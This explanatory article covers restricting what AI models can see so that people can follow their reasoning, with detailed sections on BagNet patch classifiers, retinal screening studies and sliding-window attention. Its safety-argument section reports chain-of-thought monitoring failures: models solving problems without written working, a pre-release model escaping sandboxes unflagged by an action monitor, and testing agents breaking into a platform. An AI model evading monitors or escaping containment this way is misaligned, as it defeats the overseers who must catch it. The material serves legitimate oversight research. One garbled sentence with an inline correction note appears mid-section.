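# Restricting what an AI model can see or combine so that people can follow how it works

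## What it means to restrict a model's view, and why it might help

Restricting a model's view means limiting what some part of an AI model, or of the system around it, can see or combine. A part "sees" a piece of information if that information can change what the part computes. Designers restrict models for several reasons, but the relevant one here is legibility, which is how well a person can trace which information led to an output and by what steps. Restricted systems include image classifiers that score each small patch of a photograph on its own, groups of workers who each answer a fragment of a question, and language models that have to write their reasoning down. A restriction usually reduces capability, meaning accuracy, speed or range of tasks, compared with an unrestricted model of similar size and training. There may also be leakage, where information gets past the restriction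 or passes through it in a form that its labels do not reveal.

### How information moves through a network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides what an individual unit will compute. A program runs examples through the network, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it.

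The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input that can affect it. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a unit in the first layer might take input from a 3-by-3 square of pixels. A unit in the second layer takes input from a 3-by-3 square of first-layer units, so its receptive field is 5 by 5 pixels. Each further layer like this adds two pixels to the width. Most convolutional networks also shrink the image between layers, which makes the field grow much faster, until the whole image can affect units near the top.

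Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, which it updates layer by layer. Attention moves information between tokens. Each position produces a "query", a short list of numbers, and the network compares it with a "key" from every position that this one may read. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the weight that position t puts on position t′ is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where q is the query at t, k is the key at t′ and d is their length. The weights add up to one, and position t receives the weighted sum of the "values" stored at the positions it may read. A layer's attention window is the stretch of text it may read from a given position. Because the weights depend on the words, information takes different routes in different sentences.

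A language model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output: instructions, documents, the user's message and everything the model has already written. The model produces one token, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out in this way before its answer. Within one run, information only moves upward through a fixed number of layers, so a result from a high layer can return to a low layer only as a written token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in a transformer must therefore pass through the text at some point.

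### Why ordinary networks are hard to follow

A single unit might have two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and output a + b − 1, with negative results set to zero. Switching b on raises the output from 0 to 1 if a is 1 but changes nothing if a is 0, so b's effect can't be stated without specifying a. With twenty such inputs, the other nineteen have 524,288 possible settings, and in the worst case the effect of b differs from one to the next. If the network added up a separate score for each input, twenty numbers would describe it completely.

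Real networks stack thousands of these interactions, which makes them hard to understand. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) attribute this difficulty to two dependencies: how a part of the input affects a unit depends on many other parts of the input, and how that unit affects later layers depends on many other units. Studying units one at a time does not solve this, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. A restriction removes some of these dependencies before training begins.

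### Three places to put a limit

A designer can limit the input that one part of an AI system receives, for example by capping the receptive field of a unit in an image model, narrowing an attention window, or giving a worker one sub-question without the rest of the problem.

A designer can also limit which parts may interact. In the simplest version, each part contributes a score and the model only adds the scores together. Other versions delete most of the connections between units, or force attention to put weight on only a few tokens.

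The remaining option is to limit what passes from one step to the next with a bottleneck, a point through which all information from one part of a system to another must pass. Written notes between two runs of an agent can be a bottleneck, as can a layer whose units each stand for a named concept such as "wing colour". Barez and colleagues call this use of predefined human concepts a semantic constraint and contrast it with structural constraints such as sparsity. A structural constraint lets the model form concepts that nobody listed in advance, which matters when nobody foresaw the danger.

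These limits often work only in combination. Brendel and Bethge's classifier, BagNet, is easy to follow because it both scores small patches and averages the scores. They mention an earlier network that also used small receptive fields, 14 by 14 pixels, but fed the results into a nonlinear classifier, which let the parts interact freely. In their judgement, this design did not make the network more interpretable.

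### The safety argument and its premises

The non-profit Ought gave an early form of the safety argument in a 2018 talk on factored cognition, which means solving a problem by splitting it into self-contained parts, each handled without sight of the whole. If every worker has a separate workspace and perhaps fifteen minutes, no hidden state can build up over time, and a bad outcome would have to come about through a series of recorded steps that people had endorsed. Put generally, the argument needs five premises:

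1. The restriction holds.
2. People can read what remains.
3. Someone reads it, and reads it correctly.
4. Dangerous behaviour would show there.
5. The model stays useful enough for developers to choose it.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) breaks the monitoring of written reasoning into a similar chain of conditions. Davies and Bearman remark that when several conditions look weak, the earliest one to fail shows where oversight first failed, and the same applies here.

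If the restriction does not hold, the path a person follows is not the one that produced the output, or not the only one, yet the person may still feel well informed. Written reasoning already has this problem, because models can do more and more without it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports on tests of new models before release. In one of them, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

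A restriction can be fully enforced and still leave something that people cannot read. BagNet produces a heatmap for each class, showing the evidence in each patch of the image, and predicts the class whose heatmap is most strongly coloured overall. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people four such heatmaps for a bird photograph and asked which class the model had predicted. They answered correctly 50.4% of the time when the model's prediction was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong; guessing would give 25%. Text can also be hard to understand. OpenAI recently published excerpts of its agents' reasoning alongside "plain-language interpretations". Davies and Bearman suggest that it presumably did so because readers would not have understood the original.

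Readable records help only if they are checked. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would likely have caught them if it had been running. People also tend to believe what they are shown. Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of visual explanation on bird photographs, and for each kind, participants accepted more than half of the model's wrong predictions as correct.

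The fourth premise is, to my mind's eye of most critics, the hardest to establish.

(Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled and should be deleted. The section continues from here.)

It is harder to establish whether dangerous behaviour would show in the readable part. Korbak and colleagues warn that some harmful acts may need little reasoning, and that a chain of thought can contain only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating ones stay in the model's internal numbers. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, therefore calls for evidence that a model could not cause a catastrophe without its written reasoning. Monitoring actions alone can miss dangerous behaviour. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, sealed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their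 reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused.

If the restricted model is too weak or too slow, developers will deploy something else and the restriction will protect nobody. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate an unexplained model would have to be before they preferred it. The average answers were 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones, which suggests that people would tolerate some loss of capability. Competing companies may tolerate less. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite disclosing that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

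A restriction that partly fails can still be useful. A monitor that finds a plan to sabotage a test has found a real problem, even if it would have missed other plans. Finding nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the assumptions behind the restriction hold.

### Guarantees from the wiring and tendencies from training

Some restrictions come from which connections a model has. If no chain of connections leads from a pixel to a unit, that pixel cannot affect the unit, whatever the weights or the image. Other restrictions are tendencies that training encourages, and more training can undo them.

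Korbak and colleagues make a related distinction between the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. A model has to write out steps when it cannot do a task without them, but it may also write them out when it could do without them. Even the necessity depends only partly on the model's architecture. The fixed number of layers forces the model to do long calculations through text, but people can read that text because models learn from human language, and nothing in the architecture stops the tokens from taking on other meanings. The architecture alone also doesn't determine how much a model can do within its layers. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without written steps.

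Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, show how easily training can change how complete and readable a model's reasoning is. They trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to shorten its reasoning, and had another model rate that reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On a set of hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.480 in 200 training steps. They then rewarded reasoning that carried more information about the final output than the prompt alone did. This recovered 56.3% of the lost score while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. They add that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to manipulate its reasoning.

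### Restrictions with other purposes

Many limits on a model's view serve purposes other than legibility. Engineers narrow attention windows to save computation, hospitals withhold names from a model to protect patients, and a sandbox keeps an agent away from systems it could damage. Each limit can achieve its purpose without making the model any easier to understand. The aims can also conflict. BagNet's restriction made it more legible but slower, at about 155 images a second compared with 570 for a standard network of similar design. Anwar and colleagues' shortened reasoning gained speed but lost legibility.

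### An order of work for designers

Restricting a model's view begins with a claim precise enough to be shown false, such as "no pixel outside this patch can change this patch's score" or "the second agent learns about the first agent's work only from this note". "The model is interpretable" is too vague. The claim should also specify the behaviour that a reader is supposed to catch.

The right restriction depends on what the designer wants to claim about the model. A claim that must hold for every input requires a limit built into the model's architecture. If training merely encourages the model to follow the restriction, the designer can claim only what tests support.

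Designers should next measure the gain in legibility with people or monitors doing a real task. Kim and colleagues asked participants to pick the correct prediction from four, with the class names hidden so that they could not rely on what they already knew. One such study with 50 participants cost $70. For written reasoning, Davies and Bearman recommend comparing monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or both. A persuasive explanation can score well with readers and still be wrong, so designers also need to check its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what produced the answer.

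To judge fairly how much capability a model loses when its view is restricted, researchers should compare it with an unrestricted model of similar size and training. The comparison should use the tasks the system will really face and measure speed and range as well as accuracy.

Researchers can test for leakage by changing something that a part of the model should not be able to see and checking whether that part's output changes. If the model's wiring guarantees the restriction, the output should not change at all. Where information has to pass through text, they can reword the text while keeping its meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording was carrying information that a reader would miss.

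All of this needs repeating after every change to the model, its training or the software around it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways to lose readable reasoning, including training against a monitor, accidentally letting the reasoning influence the grade, and rewarding the wrong thing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues track properties that affect monitorability in successive models for AISI. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), they found many of these properties weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

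## Image classifiers that score small patches separately

BagNet, by Brendel and Bethge, is the best-known patch-based image classifier. It scores small patches of a photograph separately and averages the scores. Because nothing outside a patch can change its score, a person can trace a decision to particular places in the image. Researchers later tested the design on medical images, where doctors can check whether those places contain signs of disease.

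### Bags of features

The idea is older than deep learning. A program can sort documents by topic by counting how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs, ignoring word order. In the 2000s, researchers applied this "bag of words" method to images. They collected small local features from many photographs, grouped similar ones into clusters and treated each cluster as a "visual word". They then represented each image as a list of counts, one for each visual word, and trained a classifier to predict the object from that list.

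Such a system is easy to follow only if the classifier that receives the counts is linear. A linear classifier multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results to get a score, so one more occurrence of a given visual word always changes the score by the same amount.

According to Brendel and Bethge, the best of these bag-of-features methods reached about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes.

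### How BagNet works

BagNet replaces the visual words with a neural network. Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with 50 layers. Units near its top have a receptive field 427 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel images the network normally processes. Much of that width comes from convolutions whose units each take input from a 3×3 square.

BagNet replaces many of the 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions. A unit in a 1×1 convolution takes input from a single position. It can still recombine all the features at that position, so the network stays deep and can detect complicated patterns, but 1×1 convolutions don't enlarge the network's receptive field. Brendel and Bethge kept enough 3×3 convolutions to give the top units a receptive field of 9, 17 or 33 pixels, and named the three versions BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33.

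For each patch, the network computes 2,048 numbers that describe its content. A linear classifier, the same one for every patch, turns these into one score per class. The scores for one class, laid out over the image, form that class's heatmap. The model averages each heatmap to get the class score:

score of class c = (1/N) Σᵢ (w_c · hᵢ + b_c)

Here N is the number of patches, hᵢ is the list of 2,048 numbers for patch i, and w_c and b_c are the weights and constant for class c. A final step, softmax, converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training requires only a label for the whole image, so nobody has to mark which patches matter.

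Suppose an image has four patches, which score 6, 2, 0 and 0 for the class "tench", a kind of fish. The class score is their average, 2. If someone blanks out the first patch and it then scores 0, the average falls to 0.5. The drop of 1.5 is a quarter of the patch's original score, and it would be the same whatever the other three patches contained, a property called additivity.

In a real BagNet the patches overlap, so changing one pixel alters the scores of every patch that contains it. Effects add up exactly only when no patch contains more than one of the changes. For changes δᵢ that are more than one patch width apart, Brendel and Bethge write:

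ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

Here x is the image and ℓ is the class score. The left side is the drop in score when all the changes happen together, and the right side is the sum of the drops when each happens alone.

The guarantee covers scores but not probabilities, because softmax computes probabilities from the differences between class scores. If "tench" scores 1 point higher than the only other class, losing 1.5 points cuts its probability from 73% to 38%. If it scores 6 points higher, the same loss only cuts its probability from 99.8% to 98.9%. To see why the model chose one class over another, a reader can therefore subtract the other class's heatmap from the chosen class's.

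Averaging alone does not make a heatmap trustworthy. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, notes that many modern classifiers also average over a grid of positions before applying a linear classifier. Their class scores are thus averages of the scores for individual grid cells, and anyone can extract a map of these cell scores without retraining the network. *Soft-CAM* (2025) builds an explicit evidence map into ordinary convolutional networks, with accuracy comparable to the originals on retinal images and chest X-rays.

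In BagNet, each cell's score depends only on the patch underneath it. In a ResNet-50, the receptive field of one cell can cover the whole picture, and in vision transformers, attention also carries information about an object into background cells, which can raise their scores for that object. A bright cell in either model's map may therefore get its score from pixels elsewhere in the picture.

### Accuracy and speed

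BagNet-17 reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. These results surprised many people in 2019 because the models had no information about how the parts of an object fit together.

Unrestricted networks are more accurate. The ResNet-50 in Karjauv's tests had a top-5 accuracy of 95.1%, but it was trained with newer methods, so the gap of 7.5 points overstates the effect of the restriction. The gap is wider when only the model's first choice counts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) lists accuracies of 41.4%, 55.1% and 61.3% for BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, compared with 80.3% for Karjauv's ResNet-50.

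BagNet is also much slower than ResNet-50, because it shrinks the image less between layers and so computes features at more positions. All three BagNet versions ran at about the same speed, so smaller patches do not make the model faster.

### What the heatmaps exposed

To find out what counted as evidence for a class, Brendel and Bethge ran BagNets on the ImageNet validation images and collected the patches with the highest scores for that class. They grouped patches from images of that class separately from patches that came from other images and could cause mistakes.

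Some of the patches that gave the strongest evidence for a tench showed human fingers against a greenish background. People who catch a tench often hold it up for the camera, so fingers predict the label well. A model that relies on them will probably have trouble recognizing a tench in a pond. Book jackets scored highly because of the text on them, which led the model to confuse them with T-shirts and websites. BagNet-33 and an unrestricted network, VGG-16, both misclassified a picture of a cleaver. BagNet-33 predicted "granny smith", and its highest-scoring patches were the edges of green cucumber slices, which look like parts of an apple.

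Looking only at the brightest spot of a heatmap can be misleading. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below. At some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original, so the number of patches in favour of a class mattered more than how strongly each one favoured it. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study may have found it so hard to pick out BagNet's prediction from four heatmaps partly because people are bad at adding up hundreds of faint colours by eye.

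### Testing whether distant parts interact

Additivity also provides a test for other networks. Brendel and Bethge divided images into a grid of squares and masked about a quarter of each image by replacing every second square in every second row with its average colour. They compared the drop in the class score from masking all these squares at once with the sum of the drops from masking each square alone. In a BagNet with patches of the same width as the squares, the two numbers are equal. In VGG-16, they were closely correlated for squares wider than about 30 pixels, so distant parts of the image hardly interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions.

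BagNet's heatmaps also helped predict which parts of an image mattered to these networks. When Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that BagNet-17 ranked highest, about 13% of the image, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.263. The best of four methods that calculate importance from ResNet-50 itself lowered it only to 0.379. A restricted model can therefore help people investigate an unrestricted one, at least where both depend on the same local evidence.

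Anyone building a patch-based model needs to check that information from outside a patch does not leak into its score. Limiting the receptive field is not enough, because information can also travel through normalisation layers, which subtract an average from each value and divide by a measure of spread. If a layer calculates that average across all positions of the current input, every position can affect every other.

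*Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) demonstrated this on synthetic sequences in which the correct label rarely changed from one position to the next. A network with a receptive field of 9 positions labelled 96.7% of positions correctly. Tian calculated that a network using only 9 positions should get no more than about 54.8% right, and that one using the whole sequence perfectly would get 97.6%. Changing one distant position at a time can fail to reveal the leak because each has only a tiny effect, but together they affect a label as much as the position being labelled does.

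After training, BagNet's batch normalisation uses fixed constants instead of computed averages, so it doesn't let pixels outside a patch affect that patch's score. Group or instance normalisation would, because both still compute averages across the image. Tian's argument was about sequences, but it follows from the definition of the layers, so it applies to images too. A leakage test should therefore change everything outside a patch at once.

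### Screening for diabetic retinopathy

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether patch scores help doctors screen for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Its early signs, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, fit inside a 33-pixel patch, so BagNet is well suited to detecting them.

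The researchers used a variant called sparse BagNet, which adds a penalty to the usual classification error during training. The penalty equals a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the patch scores. It pushes the scores of unimportant patches towards zero, which leaves fewer coloured regions on the map for a doctor to inspect. A larger λ removes more of these regions but can reduce accuracy, and the researchers chose its value using a separate set of validation images.

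The data came from a public collection of 88,702 retinal photographs of 44,351 people, supplied by a Californian screening programme. An automatic quality filter kept 45,923 photographs, of which about 34,000 were used for training and 6,956 for testing. No person's photographs appeared in more than one set. The model had to distinguish healthy retinas from those with any retinopathy, including mild cases that experienced ophthalmologists find difficult.

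Sparse BagNet classified 90.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 91.4% for a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained in the same way. They describe the two as comparable, but Sparse BagNet missed more disease. It detected 70.9% of the 1,838 diseased test images and ResNet-50 detected 76.5%, a difference of about 100 cases. This difference has little effect on overall accuracy because 73% of the test images were healthy.

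The researchers then ran both models, without further training, on ten external datasets from seven countries. Sparse BagNet's accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 97.3%. It was more accurate than ResNet-50 on five datasets and less accurate on the other five. On the largest, a Chinese dataset with more than half of the external images, ResNet-50's accuracy was 88.7% and Sparse BagNet's was 82.5%.

To check the heatmaps, three ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 test images. The researchers drew boxes around the patches with the highest scores, and 96.0% of the boxes contained a marked lesion. The figure was 78.3% for mild disease and 97.0% for moderate disease. On the external datasets with marked lesions, it ranged from 65.6% to 96.5%. Guided backpropagation, a common method for computing heatmaps from a trained network, did much worse when applied to ResNet-50, with 65.6% on the original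 data and at most 33.6% elsewhere. The researchers did not measure how many lesions the boxes missed.

In a reader study, six ophthalmologists then judged 60 images in each of three tasks. A third of the images were healthy, a third showed mild disease and a third showed moderate disease. In the first task, the ophthalmologists saw only the photograph. The second task added the model's prediction and confidence, and the third added up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring patches.

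| What the readers saw | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, healthy | Accuracy, mild disease | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 61.1% | 56.7% | 48.3% | 15.2 s |
| Photograph and prediction | 75.8% | 84.2% | 61.7% | 15.9 s |
| Photograph, prediction and boxes | 78.6% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction, which added 14.7 percentage points. The boxes added another 2.8 points, which could easily be chance. They seemed to help more with mild disease, but even there the gain over the prediction alone was not statistically significant. The boxes had a much clearer effect on speed, saving about four seconds per image compared with the prediction alone. Practice could account for some of the time saved if the readers did the three tasks in order.

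The images the model got wrong matter most for safety. The researchers deliberately included 15 of these among the 60, so the model's accuracy was 75%. On these 15, they detected no effect of the prediction or the boxes on readers' accuracy, but readers decided faster with the boxes than with the prediction alone. The study therefore provides no evidence that the boxes helped doctors catch the model's mistakes, though with so few images it could have missed a modest effect.

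In a separate check, two clinicians looked at 30 healthy images that the model had confidently classified as diseased. The boxes usually contained real abnormalities that were too few or too mild for a diagnosis. The heatmap made these errors understandable, which could help developers even if it does not help a doctor with little time.

Only six readers took part, and three of them had co-written the study and marked the lesions. Two thirds of the images showed disease, far more than in ordinary screening. A prospective trial with independent doctors would better measure the benefit in a clinic.

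### What the location does not explain

A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not why the network counted it as evidence. The score of a 33×33-pixel patch still comes from a deep network that combines 3,267 colour values in ways that are hard to follow, although a whole 224×224-pixel image has far more, at 150,528. A person can often guess what mattered in such a small patch, but the guess can be wrong. For example, a high score for a patch showing fingers does not reveal whether the network responded to their shape, their colour or the green behind them.

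Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the patch scores with examples in *This actually looks like that*. Their Proto-BagNet learns five prototypes for each class and replaces each one with the most similar real patch from the training images, so that people can see it. For a new image, the model compares every patch with every prototype. The similarity is log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where d is the squared distance between the patch's and prototype's lists of features and ε is a small constant. The model averages the five highest similarities for each prototype and uses the average only as evidence for that prototype's class.

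The researchers tested it on cross-sectional scans of the retina, looking for fatty deposits called drusen. An ophthalmologist could describe what each of the five disease prototypes showed. In 40 annotated scans, 84% of the patches that matched these prototypes contained drusen. When the researchers masked everything except the matching patches, the model separated healthy from diseased scans almost exactly as well as before, confirming that it relied on those patches.

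However, Proto-BagNet was less accurate than an ordinary BagNet or ResNet-50. It classified 96.8% of 498 test scans correctly (about 16 errors), compared with 98.8% for the ordinary BagNet (about 6) and 99.4% for ResNet-50 (about 3).

Using only the highest similarities also weakens additivity. Suppose a model averages the top two. If four patches score 6, 5, 5 and 0, blanking the first lowers the average from 5.5 to 5. If they score 6, 5, 0 and 0, blanking the first lowers it from 5.5 to 2.5. The effect of one patch depends on the others, so a reader can no longer consider it alone.

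Prototypes can also suggest a wrong explanation. Brendel and Bethge had already argued, against earlier prototype models, that two images can have similar internal features without sharing anything a person would recognise. The masking test shows which patches mattered, but not that the network matched them for the reason a doctor would give.

### Tasks that depend on arrangement

BagNet averages its patch scores, so the arrangement of the patches does not affect its classification. Brendel and Bethge give the example of a picture with five unconnected wheels, which would provide more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

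Doshi and colleagues tested this ability with visual anagrams. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. A model passes only if it recognises both objects, and guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1.2% of the time. The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, and ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The best models came close to human performance. One of them, SigLIP, a vision transformer that learned from images with captions, scored 77.8%.

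These results suggest that the restriction reduces accuracy more now, relative to unrestricted networks, than it did in 2019. Many unrestricted networks of that time made little use of how the parts of an image were arranged. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images in a way that preserved local textures but destroyed overall shapes, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the images much harder to recognize. Newer models can combine distant parts of an image, which BagNet cannot do.

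This loss does not show up in ImageNet accuracy. Another vision transformer was slightly more accurate than SigLIP on ImageNet but scored only 23.6% on the anagrams. Tests of a patch-based model should include images that differ only in the arrangement of their parts.

Medical tasks also vary in how much of an image they require. Dayanandan and Lall (2025), in *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches*, interviewed 16 clinicians about chest X-rays. The clinicians wanted to see calcification up close, but they wanted to see the whole chest when judging whether the heart was enlarged, because that depends on the heart's width relative to the chest's. A small patch cannot contain both sides of the heart, so a BagNet would have to rely on indirect signs of enlargement.

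### Choosing the patch size

A patch should be large enough to contain any feature the model has to see whole. Its size in pixels has to be judged against the resolution of the image, because a 33-pixel patch spans 15% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph but only 6% of the width of a 512-pixel retinal image.

Some tasks need very little context. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a classifier that averages the scores of 64-pixel patches to identify which of 25 image generators made a picture. It was 91.9% accurate with one patch, which covers 0.4% of a picture 1,024 pixels wide, and 98.9% accurate with 64 patches.

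Other tasks benefit from larger patches. Côté (2026), in *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images*, trained networks to recognise 20 tree species from separate patches of bark. Accuracy on single patches rose from 75.2% at 160 pixels to 89.3% at 512. When all the patches from a photograph were combined, accuracy levelled off at about 94.9% near 512 pixels. A network that processed the whole photograph at reduced size reached only 91.9%, so its wider view did not make up for losing detail and not having many patches to average over.

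Côté also compared a simple majority vote among patches with a learned weighting that gave some patches more influence. The weighting improved accuracy by 0.73 percentage points at 160 pixels and 0.16 at 512. Because these gains are small, a designer who wants people to be able to follow the model has good reason to keep the majority vote.

Larger patches make a model harder to follow because the network can combine more information inside each one. It is sensible to train the model at several patch sizes and choose the smallest one at which accuracy stops improving much. The test images need to show subjects that are not in the training data. When Côté allowed photographs of the same tree into both sets, accuracy rose to 99.9% for the patch-based model and 99.2% for the whole-photograph model, which nearly erased the measured advantage of using patches.

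### Adding context back

Some researchers have tried to recover the lost accuracy by letting patches exchange information. In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025) inserted an attention layer between BagNet-33's patch features and the final scores. They tested the model on grading two eye diseases.

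For age-related macular degeneration, which tends to have larger lesions, BagNet alone was 74.5% accurate and ResNet-50 was 78.2% accurate. The sparse version of the hybrid reached 77.3%, making up most of the difference. For diabetic retinopathy, BagNet alone was already as accurate as ResNet-50, with 85.9% against 85.7%.

The hybrid still averages a map of scores, but attention lets other patches affect each score before the averaging, so it loses the original guarantee that nothing outside a patch can change its score. In tests on images where retinopathy lesions had been marked, the regions the sparse hybrid highlighted contained lesions more often than the regions the plain BagNet highlighted. This is encouraging, but a designer would need to check it again for a new disease or camera.

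Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, combined BagNet-33 with a complete ResNet-50. On scans of people with and without a muscle disease, BagNet alone reached 85.0% accuracy, ResNet-50 alone reached 93.6% and the combination reached 94.8%. In the combined model, information from the whole image determines how much weight each local feature gets, so a patch no longer has a fixed effect that a person can look up. The resulting heatmaps matched experts' markings poorly, and the seven radiologists who reviewed them found they often lacked the anatomical precision needed for a diagnosis.

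## Limiting which words and units a transformer can connect

BagNet's small receptive fields keep each patch score local. Transformers can have a similar-looking restriction, called local or sliding-window attention, in which each position attends only to the text just before it. Engineers adopted it mainly for speed, and it does little to keep a whole model local. Other researchers have removed attention links between tokens or weights between units to make models easier to understand.

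### How local attention works

In ordinary "full" attention, a token at position t may read from itself and from every earlier position. A local layer with an attention window of W tokens allows only the last W positions. The program enforces this with a mask, a table of numbers that it adds to the attention scores before softmax:

M(t, s) = 0 if 0 ≤ t − s < W, and −∞ otherwise

Here t is the position that reads and s is the position it might read from. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, and the exponential of −∞ is zero, so every position outside the window gets a weight of exactly zero. With W = 4, position 10 reads from positions 7, 8, 9 and 10. Some programs leave the current token out of the count, so anyone who relies on the limit should test the positions on both sides of the boundary.

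For a text of T tokens, full attention computes about T²/2 scores per attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel), while local attention with a window of W tokens computes about T × W. With 131,072 tokens and a 4,096-token window, local attention computes one-sixteenth as many scores. The layer can also discard the stored keys and values of tokens that have left the window, so its memory use stops growing. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) reports that 8,192-token windows raised generation speed from 448 to 2,788 tokens per second at a length of 128,000 tokens.

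A plain window breaks many models trained with full attention. These models put surplus attention on the first few tokens, known as attention sinks, and their performance collapses once those tokens leave the window. The usual fix is to keep the first four tokens visible from every position. Later text can't affect the states of those tokens, so this exception exposes only the opening words, but a precise claim about what a layer can access has to include it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models avoid the exception. According to the research blog post *what i've been reading* (2025), they give each attention head a single learned number that absorbs the surplus and carries no information about the text.

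### Nominal reach

A stack of local layers can see much further than any one of them. After the first layer, the state at each position already contains information from the W − 1 tokens before it. The second layer reads from those states, and so picks up information from another W − 1 tokens back. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write the maximum distance after L layers as:

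R = L(W − 1)

Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, has 32 layers and a 4,096-token window, according to ZeroEntropy's *Sliding-Window Attention*. Its nominal reach, the farthest back a token can be and still affect a given position, is 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 tokens, which is longer than many novels. To guarantee that nothing more than 1,000 tokens back can affect a position, a designer of a 32-layer model would have to shrink every window to 32 tokens, which gives a reach of 32 × 31 = 992 tokens.

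Even that guarantee covers only text that the model did not write itself. A model that is generating text can repeat a fact before it goes out of reach, which keeps the fact within reach for up to R tokens after the repetition.

### Effective reach

Guangxuan Xiao argued in MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* that the useful range of stacked sliding-window layers is on the order of one window. Xiao starts with a simplified layer that replaces each token's state with a plain average over a window of W tokens, so information travels a random distance between 0 and W − 1 tokens in every layer. When the number of layers, L, is large, the total distance roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.29W√L, and each original token contributes only a tiny share of the result.

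This part of the argument shows dilution more than short range. The curve is centred L(W − 1)/2 tokens back, halfway along the nominal reach, so information from distant text would still arrive, though thoroughly blurred.

The range shrinks once the model includes residual connections. A real transformer layer adds its output to the existing state instead of replacing it, and Xiao approximates this with a weighted average:

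new state = α × old state + (1 − α) × average over the window

*LT2* (2026), which gives a formal version of the argument, describes values of α between 0.9 and 0.99 as typical of trained models.

If α is 0.9, each layer keeps 90% of a token's own state and takes 10% from the window, so a signal makes about 3.2 hops in a 32-layer model. If the window is averaged uniformly, each hop covers half a window on average, and the signal travels about 1.6 windows in total. For Mistral's window size, that is about 6,550 tokens, or 5% of the nominal reach.

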